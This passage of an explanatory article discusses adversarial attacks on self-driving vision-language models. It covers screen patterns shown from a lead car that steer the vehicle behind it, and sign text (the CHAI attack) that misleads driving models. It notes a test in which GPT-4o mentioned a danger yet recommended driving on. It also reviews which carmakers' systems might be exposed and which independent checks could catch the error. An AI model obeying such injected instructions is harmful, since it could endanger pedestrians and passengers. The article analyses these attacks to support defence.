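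The TCP result is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' finding that a GPS rule kept TCP on course. *Beyond Crash* doesn't mention the rule, so it is unclear whether the attack overcame it or the researchers' version of TCP lacked it. The paper also reports no runs in which the lead vehicle drove the same route with a blank screen, so some of the cars may have been following that vehicle rather than responding to the patterns. The patterns probably had some effect, though, because the steering changed in the intended direction after about three quarters of the switches between patterns, compared with roughly half expected by chance.

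The physical test used toy cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patterns steered the following car left and right for up to 18 seconds, but the test didn't include a route or a destination.

The attacker needs the parameters of the victim's model, or a model that behaves similarly, but doesn't need to know the planned route. To test the attack without the victim's parameters, the team tried patterns made for one version of TCP on two others. This is more like attacking a car after a software update than attacking an unfamiliar car. The attacker also has to find the right car and stay directly in front of it through traffic. On one simulated route, the attack fell short in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and light, because heavy rain blurred the screen or reflected sunlight changed its colours.

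*Beyond Crash* suggests that the victim could be a passenger in an unfamiliar city, someone politically important, or a vehicle carrying cash. A kidnapper would have a reason to use this attack, but a robotaxi's operator could detect the diversion by comparing the car's position with its planned route, whatever the camera shows.

### Which cars use these models?

An unnamed source at a self-driving company said in February 2026 that no production car yet relied solely on a vision-language model (Ismail, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, 2026). That may soon have become outdated. The Chinese carmaker XPENG launched its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) system in March (MarketBeat, *XPENG Maps Out 2027 Robotaxi Launch*). On 22 September it began rolling out a new version across its range, with a Lite version for cars with less computing power (Gasgoo, *XPENG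 Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*, 2026).

XPENG (2026) describes this model, VLA 2.0, as the layer that interprets the car's surroundings and generates actions in real time. A slower vision-language system above it plans more complex tasks. In customers' cars, the system provides driver assistance. XPENG said in August 2026 that its robotaxis also use VLA 2.0, and by November the company had begun driverless tests with passengers.

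XPENG's description of the architecture mentions no independent system that checks the model's driving decisions, though a press release could easily omit it. In October 2026, XPENG said that its G9L has automatic emergency braking at up to 150 km/h. This could stop the car if a sign caused the model to drive at a pedestrian, but only if the braking works independently of the model, which XPENG doesn't specify.

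Other companies have announced such a check for future cars. Mercedes-Benz plans to combine NVIDIA's Alpamayo, driving software that includes AI reasoning, with a parallel safety system called Halos, according to TradingPedia's *Mercedes Deepens NVIDIA Alliance for Auto-Driving Tech* (2026). The companies gave no launch date. NVIDIA says that Volvo and the ride-hailing company Bolt will also use Alpamayo in future vehicles. Mercedes is introducing a supervised door-to-door system to some Californian customers in December 2026, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, but we can't tell from the launch alone what kind of model makes the system's decisions. Manufacturers publish little about their driving software, so other cars on sale may use similar models.

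Mobileye told Ismail that an attack like CHAI would be a concern only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for all its sensing and control. In Mobileye's design, one component proposes a path, a second checks it and a third provides an alternative if the check fails. The system also uses shared maps to give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored. This is a better answer than Mobileye gave about tape and phantoms, because it explains how the car would catch the error.

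### Less skill for the attacker, more context for the car

Writing a sign takes far less expertise than computing a pattern. If a published phrase worked on a production car, anyone with a marker pen could copy it. Large letters also stay legible from further away than fine patterns do. Such signs would suit pranksters and protesters, who might enjoy filming a car as it follows one. They would suit other attackers less well, because witnesses can also read the sign and will know that someone put it there on purpose.

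A more capable model has more information it can use to reject a false instruction. Gasgoo reports that XPENG's VLA 2.0 keeps 30 seconds of information about the road and predicts other road users' movements up to six seconds ahead. If it has tracked pedestrians on a crossing for several seconds, it has strong evidence against following a "proceed" sign.

Existing tests give this hope mixed support. GPT-4o drove better than the other model in the CHAI tests but was easier to mislead, and in one answer it mentioned the danger yet recommended driving on. In the billboard study, attacks on LeapVAD lasted the longest, and Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to its memory of earlier situations. But all these models are older than the ones carmakers were installing in late 2026, and newer models may be better at weighing a sign against the rest of the scene.

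Burbano and colleagues argue that simple defences would remove much of the benefit of these models. A car that ignored all unfamiliar text could not follow a road worker's handwritten sign, and a car on a public street cannot verify the identity of everyone who might need to direct it. They conclude that the model has to check whether an instruction makes sense in its surroundings.

An independent check can do part of this work, depending on what the false sign tells the car to do.

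| False instruction | What could contradict it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on while people are crossing | Radar, lidar, emergency braking | The check must not depend on the misled model |
| Turn into another street | Map and planned route | Genuine diversions also leave the planned route |
| Stop because the road is closed | Other traffic driving past | On an empty road, a genuine closure looks the same |

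An instruction to drive on when a person is in the road is the most dangerous kind, but it is also the easiest to check, because radar can detect the person without reading anything. A fake "road closed" sign is much harder to reject. Many human drivers would also obey a convincing one, so a car that can read such signs becomes vulnerable to a trick that already works on people.
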